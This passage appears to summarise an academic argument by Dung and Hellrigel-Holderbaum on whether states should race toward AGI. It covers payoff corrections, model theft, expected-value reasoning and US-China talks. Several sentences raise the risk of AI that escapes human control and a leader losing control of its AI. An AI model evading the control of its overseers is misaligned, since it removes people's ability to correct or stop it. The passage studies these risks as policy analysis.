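The first correction accounts for the dangers of moving fast, such as nuclear instability or AI that escapes human control. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Better technical safety wouldn't stop a government from misusing AI it controlled, or keep a losing state from starting a preventive war.

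The second correction reflects doubt that the leader could dominate everyone else. If AI improves through a series of levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so it would need a long lead. Followers could prevent that by copying the leader's methods, training on its models' outputs or stealing the models themselves. Theft is possible because AI companies are generally thought to have reached only the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth is meant to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states.

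The short lags between public models are consistent with this part of the argument, though a stolen model would help a state with few chips much less than one with many. AI-driven research could still carry the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone caught up, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, leaving no state with the advantage. Their answer is weaker for a narrow advantage such as codebreaking, which might need only one very capable system under close supervision.

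In the last row of the corrected payoffs, a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better when the rival races. The case for restraint depends on the further claim that a state's decision changes what its rival does.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that China will race if the United States does. If racing is worth 3 to the United States when China holds back and 1 when China races too, its expected value is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. Holding back is worth more than 1.2 only if it lowers the chance of China racing below 60 per cent. By these numbers, the United States should race if China would race almost regardless, as supporters of racing fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would add the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety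 standards with inspections and penalties, which would make mutual restraint worth more than 3. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

They thought in 2025 that a race to AGI had not yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. Chinese developers were still releasing strong open-weight models in late 2026, but the US government's language had become more competitive. The two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models in May. Bessent attributed China's interest in those talks to the American lead. If he was right, staying ahead helped persuade China to negotiate, and a state that held back too early might have had less leverage.
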